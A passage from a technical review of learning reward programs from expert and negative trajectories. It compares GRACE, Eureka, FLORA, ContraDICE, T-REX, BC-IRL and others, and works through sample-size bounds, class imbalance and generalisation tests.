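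The program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, instead takes a list of unnamed numbers as input, and its comments describe which values are typical of the expert and which of the learner. For MuJoCo, the language model wrote a debugging function that compared the two datasets feature by feature, computing means, standard deviations, percentiles and Cohen's d (the difference between two means in units of standard deviation). The reward program turns such differences into bonuses and penalties.

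Feature 5 has the largest coefficient, adding 3 to the reward for each unit above zero. In the usual layout of Hopper's data, this feature is the robot's forward speed, so the term probably rewards hopping forward. The program penalises high values of six other features, and the only reason stated in its comments is that such values indicate the learner.

The comments for features 0 and 1 don't match the code. They describe a bonus for negative values, labeled as typical of the expert, and a penalty for positive ones. With feature 0 at −1, the program adds 2 × (−1) and subtracts 0.5, for a total of −2.5. At +1 the total is −2. Both values reduce the reward, and the one supposedly typical of the expert reduces it slightly more.

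Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards still performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, so a reward program can be useful even if it doesn't make the task clear. But a rule based on differences between two datasets may stop working when the comparison data change. If the learner had moved forward as fast as the expert but with a different posture, feature 5 would not have separated them, and the search would have been unlikely to produce a program that rewarded speed.

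### Eureka, which needs to know success already

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had already combined a language model with evolutionary search over reward programs. It gives GPT-4 the environment's source code and a written description of the task. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes 16 programs, and an agent trains on each one that runs. Eureka scores the trained agents with the task's true measure of success. The best program goes into the next prompt, along with a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training.

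Eureka therefore addresses a different problem from GRACE. It needs an existing measure of success, which may give a signal too rarely for an agent to learn from, and searches for a reward that makes learning easier. Ma and colleagues report that its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. GRACE has no measure of success, so it uses the labelled trajectories instead.

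Eureka and GRACE also find mistakes in reward programs differently. If a Eureka program rewards the wrong behaviour, the agent trained on it is likely to do badly on the true measure, and Eureka picks a program that scores better. A single Eureka run involves up to 80 such training sessions. GRACE can compare about 2,000 programs without training an agent, but unless it adds learner-generated trajectories, it can only catch mistakes that show up in the data it started with.

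*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still scores rewards as Eureka does, by training an agent on every candidate and selecting by true task performance. It gives the language model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, stabilising the best one and combining good ones. It also keeps the five best programs from all rounds, so that one bad round cannot erase earlier progress.

### Reward programs from demonstrations since GRACE

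Other methods reduce repeated training or rely more on demonstrations. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes CARD, which refines reward code using feedback on trajectories without retraining an agent each time, and PROF, which works from recorded data. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), another survey, describes ELEMENTAL, in which a vision-language model writes the features and inverse reinforcement learning combines them into a reward. This survey also warns that a precise program can still miss the intended behaviour if its available variables omit something important.

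Demonstrations can also improve rewards that aren't programs. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses a few demonstrations to refine the written instruction given to a vision-language model, which then judges from images whether a robot has succeeded. Without this refinement, such models often detect success too early.

FLORA, from *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is more similar to GRACE. It learns a reward program from five successful demonstrations and no negative trajectories. A language model writes the program's structure, and a numerical search sets its thresholds and weights. Three of the demonstrations guide this search, and the other two help choose between structures.

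FLORA uses the order of events within each successful attempt instead of negative trajectories. A program scores well if it identifies the current stage of the task, its output rises steadily over time, and few steps produce a negative shaping reward. GPT-4.1 labels the stages. Early moments of a successful attempt thus serve as examples of what should earn less reward, much like the expert's unfinished states in GRACE's preprint.

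FLORA has an easier problem because the environment already signals success. The program only supplies a potential function for reward shaping, so FLORA doesn't have to infer the task.

Xu and colleagues used random trajectories only to test the inferred reward. On simulated robot tasks, they mixed ten successes, ten partial successes and ten random trajectories, and compared each method's ranking of them with the ranking given by the simulator's reward. The rank correlation was 0.80 for FLORA and 0.53 for the best competing method. When they replaced FLORA's reward program with a neural network trained on the same demonstrations and the same score, the network tracked progress through successful attempts slightly better, but the rank correlation fell to 0.60 because the network had not learned to give failures a low reward. Writing the reward as a program therefore seems to supply some of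 the information that GRACE gets from negative trajectories.

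## How many expert and how many negative trajectories are needed?

In GRACE's BabyAI experiment, Sapora and colleagues varied the number of expert and random trajectories separately. For each of the 20 levels, they gave the search one, two, four or eight trajectories of each kind and ran it until it reached maximum fitness on them. They measured the resulting reward program's accuracy on the remaining trajectories, about 1,000 per level. The table combines all 20 levels, and its last row and column are simple means.

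| Random trajectories | 1 expert | 2 experts | 4 experts | 8 experts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| **2** | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| **4** | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| **8** | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| **Mean** | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.98 | |

Accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of expert trajectories. Mean accuracy rose from 0.53 with one expert trajectory to 0.98 with eight, but was almost the same with one random trajectory as with eight. Adding random trajectories steadily improved accuracy only when there were eight expert ones, from 0.95 to 1.00. With four expert trajectories, accuracy was lowest with eight random ones. With one expert trajectory, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.46 when a second random trajectory was added, then recovered to 0.59 with eight random ones.

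The grid has no error bars, so these dips may be noise from the search. They could also be real, because a search given one success and many states to reject may settle on a rule so narrow that it rejects other successes too. If noise alone can change a result by 0.15, a gain of 0.05 is weak evidence that the extra random trajectories helped, although the steady rise across four runs makes it somewhat stronger. An average of 0.95 could mean that every level lost a little, or that 19 levels were perfect and one failed completely.

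Sapora and colleagues call the results with one expert trajectory "non-trivial". That description fits 0.46 better if that number is the preprint's fitness than if it is ordinary accuracy. Fitness is the fraction of positive states above the threshold minus the fraction of negative states above it, so an uninformative reward scores 0, and 0.46 corresponds to judging 73% of states correctly. If 0.46 is accuracy with both classes weighted equally, it is slightly worse than guessing, which would score 0.5.

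### More expert trajectories usually help

Expert-only IRL also normally improves with more expert data. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests this in several environments by inferring rewards from increasingly large sets of trajectories drawn from an optimal policy. Over 50 repeats, the error of the inferred reward fell as the number of trajectories rose.

The number of trajectories needed depends on how far the test conditions differ from the training conditions. *BC-IRL* (2023) compares its method, also called BC-IRL, with AIRL using 5 to 100 demonstrations. Under the training conditions, both methods did about as well with few demonstrations as with many. In a harder test, AIRL's success rate fell from 93% to 84% with fewer demonstrations, while BC-IRL's stayed near-perfect even with 5. In the hardest test, cutting the demonstrations from 100 to 25 lowered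 BC-IRL's success rate from 76% to 56% but raised AIRL's from 38% to 48%, which shows how noisy such comparisons can be. GRACE's test trajectories come from the same levels and the same two agents as its training trajectories, so eight expert trajectories may not be enough for a harder test.

GAIL needs far more expert data than GRACE. In a later preprint by Sapora and colleagues, increasing the number of expert trajectories from 10 to 200 raised GAIL's return from 790 to 1,982 on Walker and from 3,871 to 5,521 on Ant, two of the simulated robots. The preprint omits GAIL's BabyAI results with eight expert trajectories because its success rate was near zero on most tasks. GAIL had plenty of negatives, since its learner keeps producing new ones. However, the agents' success rates depend on training as well as on the reward, so this comparison doesn't show how many expert trajectories are needed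 to infer a good reward.

### Why one random trajectory can be enough

In the grid, GRACE can reach an accuracy of 0.95 with one random trajectory per level. Sapora and colleagues did not test the possible explanations separately, so the grid doesn't show why.

In BabyAI, a negative trajectory can supply many more examples than an expert one. Only the last state of each expert trajectory counts as positive, so eight expert trajectories give eight positive examples. Every state a random agent passes through counts as negative, and the agent seldom finishes early on the harder levels. Sapora and colleagues limit episodes to 100 steps when they train agents. If the same limit applied to the random agent, a single trajectory could supply about 100 negative examples.

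Random trajectories also resemble one another, because an agent moving at random around a small room reaches much the same kinds of states every time. Expert trajectories can differ in ways that matter more to the reward. For example, one early BabyAI program recognised only balls and keys as targets, and a later version added boxes. One successful trajectory whose instruction names a box is enough to show that a box can be the target, whereas a random agent could pass any number of boxes without showing this.

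The expert's own earlier states may partly substitute for negative trajectories. In the preprint, the expert's unfinished states count as negatives, and eight expert trajectories contain about 150 of them. It is unclear from the conference version whether the BabyAI runs also used these states as negatives. If they did, the negative examples in the row with one random trajectory came from nine trajectories.

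A run without random trajectories would show how much they contribute, but Sapora and colleagues report no such run, since their grid starts at one. The 0.95 shows that one random trajectory can be enough alongside eight expert ones, but not that any are needed.

The last explanation for GRACE's efficiency, which Sapora and colleagues themselves suggest, is the language model's prior knowledge. If the model has already learned what "go to the red ball" means, it needs examples mainly to learn how the grid encodes balls, colours and directions. Replacing the words in the instructions with arbitrary symbols would test this, because the model would then have to infer the task from the trajectories alone.

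This applies to mistakes that ordinary random behaviour exposes. If a faulty reward overvalues something that a random agent does in only one trajectory in 1,000, eight random trajectories have a 0.8% chance of including it, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. In general, a 95% chance requires about 3/p trajectories, where p is the share of trajectories that contain the behaviour. For rare mistakes, it takes much less effort to produce one negative trajectory on purpose than to wait for a random agent to produce one.

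### A few failures among many successes

Negative trajectories can help even when expert data is plentiful, which suggests that they do more than make up for a shortage of it. Shiarlis and colleagues tested IRLF in their contrasting navigation scenario, where the failures seek out the obstacle that the expert avoids. The successes began from 5, 50, 200 or 2,000 starting states, and the failures always from 5. After 60 iterations, IRLF came closer than expert-only IRL to the expert's return from new starting states, and this advantage persisted as the number of starting states for successes rose.

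With 2,000 starting states, the expert-only learner almost certainly had enough examples. Its remaining disadvantage may again reflect slower learning, since training stopped after 60 iterations. The failures were deliberately bad, so the result doesn't directly apply to random trajectories. Shiarlis and colleagues never varied the number of failures, so we don't know whether one would have been enough or 50 would have been better.

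Hoang and colleagues varied the numbers of good and bad trajectories for ContraDICE separately, not in a full grid like GRACE's. With one good trajectory, they increased the number of bad ones from zero and found that ten were enough for the best performance on all eight walking and hand-manipulation tasks, though even one gave good results. Without any bad data, they tried 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 good trajectories and found that three to five were enough.

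From these results, they estimate that two to five bad trajectories are worth about one good one. If one good and ten bad trajectories do as well as three to five good ones, the ten bad ones replace two to four good ones, or one good trajectory for every 2.5 to 5 bad ones. This estimate assumes that the two settings reach the same peak and that each bad trajectory adds as much as the last.

ContraDICE also learns from a large unlabelled set, which contains more expert trajectories (100 in each hand task) and all the inferior data from which Hoang and colleagues drew the ten bad trajectories. Those ten therefore add no new behaviour, but their labels help the learner recognise the bad behaviour in the unlabelled set, which is much easier than inferring a reward from eleven trajectories. The experiment also measures the final policy's performance, not the accuracy of the reward.

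More negative trajectories don't help every method. SafeDICE, which learns from negative and unlabelled data, gained little as the negative set grew, and the adapted version of DWBC learned only the Hopper task. With enough expert data, ILID, which discards recorded steps unconnected to good behaviour, could beat the version of ContraDICE without negative data on the walking tasks. Hoang and colleagues recommend ContraDICE mainly where expert data are scarce.

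In their earlier work on UNIQ, which uses no labelled expert trajectories, Hoang and colleagues compared sets of 1, 5 and 10 undesirable trajectories. DWBC and SafeDICE got worse as the set shrank, and UNIQ did best of the three with only one trajectory. UNIQ's objective requires the average reward of undesirable behaviour, which a single trajectory estimates poorly. The method therefore takes the average over the much larger unlabelled set and weights each step by the density ratio of undesirable to unlabelled data. It needs the labelled trajectory only to estimate these weights. Like ContraDICE, UNIQ can work with few labelled trajectories because it also uses a large amount of unlabelled data.

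### Replacing successes with failures

Adding negative trajectories to a fixed set of successes also increases the total amount of data, so testing whether a failure is worth more than another success requires replacing one with the other. Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021) did this in *Ergodic imitation* for a simulated robot arm that had to wipe a table without touching an object on it.

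The method learns a target distribution instead of a reward. It records how much time each demonstration spends in each part of the workspace, averages these distributions over the positive demonstrations and subtracts those of the negative ones. A controller then moves the arm so that the time it spends in each place matches this target as closely as possible. When all the demonstrations are negative, the method starts from a uniform distribution, which treats every place as equally good, and subtracts the demonstrations from it.

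| Demonstrations | Result over 10 runs |
|---|---|
| 5 positive | Some collisions |
| 3 positive, 2 negative | No failures, median success of 100% |
| 2 negative | Very few collisions, but little of the table wiped |

The mixed set of three positive and two negative demonstrations performed better than the set of five positive ones, with less recorded movement. Each positive demonstration lasted 40 to 50 seconds and each negative one 18 to 25, so the mixed set contained 156 to 200 seconds of movement and the all-positive set 200 to 250. Two demonstrations of what to avoid were evidently more useful here than two more examples of wiping. Negative demonstrations suit this task because the successful ones show the object only as an area left unwiped, and five of them leave many other areas unwiped too.

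Kalinowska and colleagues also used recordings of 24 people trying to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and balance it. For each person, they combined three successful attempts with three failed ones. The resulting controller kept the pole up for longer than one built from that person's successes alone. The positive-only example they show uses three successes, so the mixed controller probably had twice as many demonstrations. In a third task, reaching past an obstacle, adding 3 negative demonstrations to 13 positive ones made the region to avoid clearer. This also increased the total number of demonstrations, which only the wiping experiment kept fixed.

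With three failed demonstrations and no expert ones, the controller could balance the pole, though it took about 20 seconds to get it upright. People who fail at this task spend most of their time with the pole away from the top, so subtracting that time from a uniform distribution leaves upright as one of the best positions. Kalinowska and colleagues consider learning from failures alone impractical for most tasks. In a larger state space, too many of the states that the failures never visited are no better than the ones they did.

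No good evidence supports a single best ratio of expert to negative trajectories, and the mixes that Lee et al. and Xie et al. tried don't establish one.

### What a perfect fit on eight trajectories proves

An accuracy of 1.00 on held-out data means much more than a perfect fit on the training data. To see how little the fit proves, suppose someone chooses a reward before seeing any trajectories, and it then makes no errors on eight trajectories of one class, expert or negative. An error here means misjudging at least one state in the trajectory. If the reward's true error rate on new trajectories of that class is e, the chance of seeing no errors in eight is (1 − e)⁸, which is at most exp(−8e). Allowing a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion, split evenly between the two classes, we set exp(−8e) to 0.025 and get

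e = ln(2/0.05)/8 = 0.46.

A perfect record on eight trajectories therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 46%. Solving (1 − e)⁸ = 0.025 exactly lowers this to 37%, which is still high. Under the simpler bound, an error rate below 5% requires 74 error-free trajectories per class, and one below 1% requires 369. Counting states instead of trajectories would overstate the evidence. A random trajectory may contain 100 states, but each depends on the one before, so they are not 100 independent tests.

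GRACE's position is worse, because the search writes up to about 2,000 programs and keeps the one that fits best. With so many candidates, some may fit by luck. If all 2,000 were fixed in advance, covering every one of them would change the bound to

e = ln(2 × 2,000/0.05)/8 = 1.41.

The bound guarantees nothing here because it is at least 1, and no error rate can exceed 1. Supporting an error rate below 5% would take 226 trajectories per class. Even that figure is too low for GRACE, because the language model writes each new program after seeing where earlier ones failed on the same trajectories.

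The BabyAI grid shows the same problem in practice. Sapora and colleagues ran every search to its maximum training fitness, yet accuracy on the other trajectories ranged from 0.46 to 1.00. A user could not have told from the training scores which of these rewards to trust.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the candidate programs have no particular connection to the task. Programs from a language model that understands the instruction are much more likely to be right, which is probably why eight trajectories worked so well. Fitting the training trajectories can't confirm that the model understood, but testing on about 490 held-out trajectories of each class can. A reward that makes no errors on them has an error rate below about 0.8%, provided that new trajectories come from the same source.

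### When one class has far more examples

Datasets often contain many more negative examples than positive ones, and the imbalance can distort a reward that comes from a classifier. Suppose the training data contain n_E expert examples and n_N negative ones, and ordinary logistic training pools them so that each example counts equally. The larger class then gets more weight, and the best discriminator's log-odds become

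log(p_E(x)/p_N(x)) + log(n_E/n_N).

The first term is the log density ratio, and the second is the same for every x. With 8 expert and 800 negative examples, the second term is ln(0.01), or about −4.6. Even equal numbers of trajectories can produce these counts, for example when eight expert trajectories contribute one positive state each and eight random ones contribute 100 states each.

Subtracting 4.6 from every score doesn't change the ranking of states. If all episodes have the same length, it doesn't change the ranking of trajectories either, since each loses the same total. But if the agent can end an episode early, each extra step lowers the trajectory's total by another 4.6.

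In the earlier task, the goal scored 2.71, the corridor −0.12 and the hazard −3.00. Suppose entering the hazard also ends the episode, and an agent stands next to it with three corridor steps between itself and the goal. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns 3 × (−0.12) + 2.71 = 2.35, and entering the hazard returns −3.00. After the shift, walking to the goal returns −16.1 and entering the hazard −7.6, so the agent enters the hazard because that ends the episode sooner. If the expert had supplied 100 times as many examples as the random agent, the shift would be +4.6, and the agent could gain by staying in the corridor instead of finishing.

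Averaging within each class before adding the two parts removes the shift, because each class then has the same total weight however many examples it contains. Both versions of GRACE's fitness do this, as do the classifiers in ContraDICE. The averaging matters most for GRACE in the phone tasks, which have 28 expert recordings and about 800 negative ones. If each recording contributed the same number of states, pooling them would lower every score by about 3.4. IRLF also uses averages, so 2,000 starting states for successes don't outweigh five for failures.

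Averaging makes each negative state count for less as more are added. With 8 positive and 800 negative states, misjudging one positive state lowers the preprint's fitness by 0.125, but misjudging one negative state lowers it by only 0.00125. A serious flaw that shows up in only one of a thousand random negative states therefore barely changes the fitness. Since GRACE picks parents in proportion to exp(fitness), a program that fixes such a flaw is only about 0.1% more likely to become a parent than one that doesn't. The rewriting prompt partly makes up for this by including a sample of misjudged states, so the language model can still correct the code when only one negative state remains wrong.

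## Does the recovered reward hold on trajectories kept out of training?

A perfect fit on a few training trajectories proves little, so researchers also test rewards on trajectories kept out of training. They call success "generalisation", but use the word for at least four different tests, some much harder than others.

The video game CoinRun shows how the tests differ. The player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is always on the right. An agent can therefore confuse running right with getting the coin, as *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes. Suppose an inferred reward has the same fault and is given simply for running right.

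| What is new in the test | Example | Does the test expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories, from the same sources | More games by the same expert and the same random player | No, because the expert still runs right and the random player mostly doesn't |
| Starting states | The player starts to the right of the coin | Yes, because the reward points away from the coin |
| Tasks or environments | The coin is on the left | Yes, for the same reason |
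| Behaviour better or stranger than any in training | A player jumps over the coin and keeps running | Yes, because the reward is as high as for getting the coin |

GRACE's held-out test uses new trajectories from the same sources.

### What a perfect score supports

Sapora and colleagues trained on eight expert and eight random trajectories per BabyAI level and measured an accuracy of 1.0 on the held-out trajectories, about 492 of each kind, on all 20 levels. The result was the same whether each level had its own reward program or a single program, which also received the instruction, covered all of them. BabyAI generates its rooms at random, so the test included new layouts but no new levels.

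The reasoning applied earlier to eight training trajectories also works for a held-out test. If a reward makes no errors on n trajectories of one class, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 492 held-out expert trajectories, the limit e is about 0.6%. The search did not use these trajectories, so e needs no correction for the 2,000 programs the search tried. The printed accuracy of 1.00 could be rounded up from a result with two errors among the 492, which would raise e to about 1.3%.

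The phone tasks also reached 1.0, but on far fewer expert trajectories. The 28 expert recordings include 12 of someone setting a timer and 8 for each of the two stopwatch tasks. Sapora and colleagues held out 20% of these recordings and 20% of the negatives from other apps.

| Test data with no errors | Trajectories | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, expert, one level | 492 | 0.6% |
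| Phone, other apps | about 160 | 1.9% |
| Phone, expert, all three clock tasks | about 6 | 39% |
| Phone, expert, timer only | 2 | 78% |

A reward that rejected three out of four correctly set timers would still have a 6% chance of accepting both held-out ones. To show that its error rate is below 5%, the reward would have to accept all of 59 held-out expert recordings.

### Why random negatives make an easy test

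These limits apply only to trajectories like those in the test. Suppose the test contains several kinds of trajectory, where kind k makes up a share qₖ and the reward misjudges a share eₖ of it. The overall error rate is then

e = Σ qₖ eₖ.

A reward can misjudge every trajectory of some kind and still do very well on held-out trajectories if that kind is rare. Suppose one random trajectory in 1,000 is a near-miss that the reward mistakes for success. A sample of 492 random trajectories has a 61% chance of containing none. But if an agent trained on this reward produces the near-miss half the time, the reward will misjudge half of that agent's trajectories.

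Some of GRACE's mistakes are of this type. In the BabyAI level OpenTwoDoors, the agent has to open two doors in a given order, and GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. The expert always opens them in the right order, and a random agent rarely opens both, so a reward for opening both doors would separate the expert and random trajectories almost perfectly. In SortColors, the agent has to move a red ball to the right-hand room and a blue ball to the left-hand room. Some of the proposed rewards only checked whether the agent had picked up and dropped both balls, regardless of where.

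Negatives from other apps have the same weakness, since a program can reject most of them just by checking which app is open.

*Causal confusion* is the usual name for relying on a feature that merely accompanies success. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied it in rewards learned from pairwise comparisons of trajectories. These rewards were about as accurate on held-out comparisons as on training ones, yet even some with over 99% accuracy failed to train good agents.

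A same-source test can be harder than GRACE's if its negatives show robots that failed while attempting the task rather than robots that moved at random. *RoboFailAtlas* has 29,500 annotated trajectories of simulated robots, including many kinds of failure, and holds out a tenth for testing. But it splits the data by trajectory, so the same 50 tasks can appear in both training and testing.

### New starting states and goals

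The standard earlier result on new starting states is from *BC-IRL* (2023), which found that maximum-entropy methods, including AIRL, learn rewards that overfit the demonstrations. These methods raise the reward where the expert goes and lower it where the learner goes instead. The resulting reward is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour, but it gives little guidance to an agent that starts elsewhere.

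The BC-IRL method judges a reward by what an agent learns from it. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and takes a training step on the current reward.
2. The method compares the updated agent's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states, using the average squared difference.
3. It adjusts the reward so that the same training step would have brought the agent's actions closer to the expert's.

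The agent explores while it trains, so the reward has to be useful away from the demonstrations too.

In the simplest experiment, a point moves across a plane towards a goal at the centre. Four demonstrations approach the goal from different sides and together form an X. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the X and low everywhere else, while BC-IRL's reward rose steadily towards the goal from every direction. A new agent was then trained on each frozen reward, from starting positions that did not overlap with those used to learn the reward.

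| Method | Final squared distance to goal, old starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, computed exactly | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Not all of these differences are evidence of poor generalisation. Guided cost learning had already failed from the old starting states. The results for AIRL and exact maximum entropy IRL varied so much across three runs that their standard errors, 0.78 and 0.62, exceed the averages. The clearest evidence of poor generalisation comes from f-IRL, another maximum-entropy method, whose error rose from 0.08 to 1.04 with a standard error of 0.15.

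AIRL's agent also reached the goal, with an error of 0.08, when it trained for three times as long. The X has its highest values near the centre, so the reward located the goal roughly correctly. However, it lacked a signal to lead an agent there from a new position.

A larger experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of a goal. The goals in the 100 demonstrations were inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes around it. The success rates below are for new agents trained on each reward, and for AIRL's original agent without further training.

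| Side of test cube | Goals inside the training cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | AIRL's original agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 51% | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| 0.40 m | 12.5% | 100% | 94% | 57% |
| 0.55 m | 5% | 76% | 34% | 38% |

AIRL's reward worked well until nearly all the goals lay outside the training cube. Training a new agent on it was then no better than keeping the old agent, so the reward had lost its main advantage over a copied policy. The results were almost the same when the tests excluded the training region, with 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL in the largest cube.

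AIRL's comparison data come from a learner that keeps improving, but its reward still overfitted. Fixed random trajectories alone are unlikely to prevent this, because a density ratio between expert and random data is also highest where the expert goes and the random agent doesn't. The form of the reward may matter more. One of GRACE's BabyAI programs gives an agent at distance d from its target a reward of 1/(1 + d). This formula works from any starting position where the target is visible, but Sapora and colleagues did not test it on starts outside the training range.

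### New environments

A reward that was perfect before can stop working when the environment changes. Suppose a learner infers the shaped reward from the nine-cell grid, where the step from B2 into C2 earns a reward of 0.45, but assigns the 0.45 to the action of moving right from B2. In the original grid, this makes no difference.

If a wall is added between B2 and C2, moving right from B2 leaves the agent in place but still gives a reward of 0.45. Pushing against the wall forever returns 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5, whereas going around it to the goal returns 0.729. No trajectory from the original grid, expert or random, could have revealed this problem.

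Rolland and colleagues give a condition that guarantees that a reward fitting two experts in different environments will produce an optimal policy in a third. The recovered reward can differ from the true one. If the difference also acts as shaping in the new environment, the optimal policy stays the same. In the example, the wall turns harmless shaping into a reward for standing still.

This guarantee comes from having experts in several environments and doesn't depend on negative trajectories. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers the case without such extra information. It points out that the usual ways of choosing among the remaining rewards either rely on knowledge of the task or are biased towards some of the policies an expert could demonstrate.

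### Better and stranger behaviour

T-REX, a method from 2019, tests whether a reward learned from poor demonstrations can recognise good behaviour. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations from worst to best and trained a neural network to predict the ranking. If J is a trajectory's total inferred reward, the network's probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i is

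exp J(j) / (exp J(i) + exp J(j)).

Every trajectory except the best acts as a negative for those ranked above it. An all-zero reward gives every pair a probability of 0.5, so it fits the ranking poorly. The method also compares short pieces of trajectories, so a handful of demonstrations yields thousands of training pairs.

For three simulated robots, the demonstrations came from successive stages of an agent's training. In the hardest setting, T-REX received only the 9 worst trajectories for two of the robots and the 12 worst for the third. Brown and colleagues then plotted inferred against true returns for trajectories that included some much better than any T-REX had received. Inferred and true returns were strongly correlated for HalfCheetah and Hopper, but less so for the four-legged Ant.

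They repeated the test on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game. The inferred returns correlated with the true ones well beyond the demonstrated range in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Breakout, an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. The correlation was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero. In Pong, the inferred reward assigned higher values to long, close games, which suggests that it was based on a superficial correlate of a better ranking.

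T-REX tolerated some mistakes in the ranking. On Hopper, it still worked when about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When people ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, they ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, and the trained agents still outscored the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

These results show that a reward can generalise beyond the behaviour it was learned from, but T-REX's ranking carries more information than GRACE's two labels. The ranking shows which changes turn terrible behaviour into mediocre behaviour, and T-REX assumes that further changes of the same kind lead to good behaviour. A random trajectory labelled only as negative does not show which changes improve behaviour among the better trajectories.

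In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, even when that behaviour is poor. They trained it on 1,280 simulated robot tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. The model then inferred rewards for new tasks of the same type.

In one test, the new task was to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the goal. Agents trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, AIRL and behavioural cloning made no progress. The approach is demanding, since someone must already know the rewards of many similar tasks, and the new demonstrators must behave like those in training.

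When the labelled states didn't cover every region that an agent might explore, the model sometimes inferred a reward that the agent could exploit without doing the task. The labelled states show where the reward should be low, as negative trajectories do in other methods, and both fail when they miss a region.

### The same learner with and without negatives

The experiments with GRACE, BC-IRL and T-REX don't isolate what negative trajectories contribute. A clean comparison would train one reward learner twice on the same expert trajectories, once with added negatives and once with an equal number of extra expert trajectories. It would then test both rewards on held-out near-misses, such as BabyAI trajectories in which the agent opens the right doors in the wrong order. Using random trajectories as the negatives in one run and near-misses in another would also show which kind of negative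 matters.

Two projects from 2026 come close, but both train vision-language models to score robot videos using a written instruction, so neither infers the task from demonstrations alone.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) start with a model that learns from videos of successful attempts to predict how much of the task the robot has completed. They then add comparisons between pairs of videos. Some pairs need no failed attempts, because the worse video can be a success played partly in reverse or a success at a different task. Finally, they add real failed attempts.

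Each version was tested on simulated tasks that were not in its training data, and on 976 videos from real robots and people in new settings. The score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training data | Simulated tasks | Real videos |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Successes, with comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Successes and failures, with comparisons | 0.92 | 0.64 |

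Assuming there were no ties, adding failures raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 87% to 96% in simulation and from 77% to 82% on the real videos. The real videos include partly successful attempts as well as clear failures, which makes them a much harder test than rejecting random behaviour. In simulation, however, adding 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes also more than doubled the training data, and Liang and colleagues did not test adding the same number of successes instead. On the real videos, comparisons made from successes alone helped more than the failures did.

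*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) made near-misses out of successful videos by changing the instruction or by cutting the video off before the robot had finished. With a changed instruction, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial failure to put it on a shelf. The paper's models score each video from 1 to 5, and no task description appears in both the training and the test data. The table gives the average error for the smaller model.

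| Training data | Full test | Natural attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and natural failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed instructions and cut videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the artificial near-misses made the model worse on the full test than it was before training. Adding them cut the error from 1.450 to 0.845. But in most of the full test, the negatives were generated by the same procedure as those in training, so part of this gain may come from learning to recognise negatives made that way.

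The last column avoids this problem because it uses videos of robots attempting the tasks, scored by human evaluators. The artificial near-misses made almost no difference there. Every trained version had already learned from natural failures on the same type of robot, so we can't tell from this experiment whether artificial near-misses would help a model that had no natural ones.

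## Does such a reward train an agent to do the task, and which negatives repair it?

A held-out test checks a reward on existing trajectories. Training an agent on the reward is a harder test, because the agent searches for the behaviour with the highest reward and may find states that no dataset contains. If the reward overvalues one of those states, the agent will tend to end up there.

The near-miss example in the previous section showed how a mistake that is rare in the data can become common in the agent's behaviour. In general, let p(x) be the share of the data that shows behaviour x, and d(x) that behaviour's share of what the trained agent does. If the reward's average error over the data is ε, its average error over the agent's behaviour can be as large as

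ε × max d(x)/p(x).

If a near-miss makes up one in 1,000 trajectories in the data but half of the agent's trajectories, it is 500 times as common in the agent's. This ratio can become very large when most of the data comes from random trajectories, because they contain little skilled behaviour.

### How well GRACE's rewards train agents

Sapora and colleagues trained BabyAI agents for 10 million steps on three kinds of reward: the true reward, which is given only for success; a GRACE program inferred from eight expert trajectories per level; and GAIL's reward, learned from 2,000. All the agents used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, with the same network and settings. The table gives success rates on some of the 20 levels.

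| Level | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
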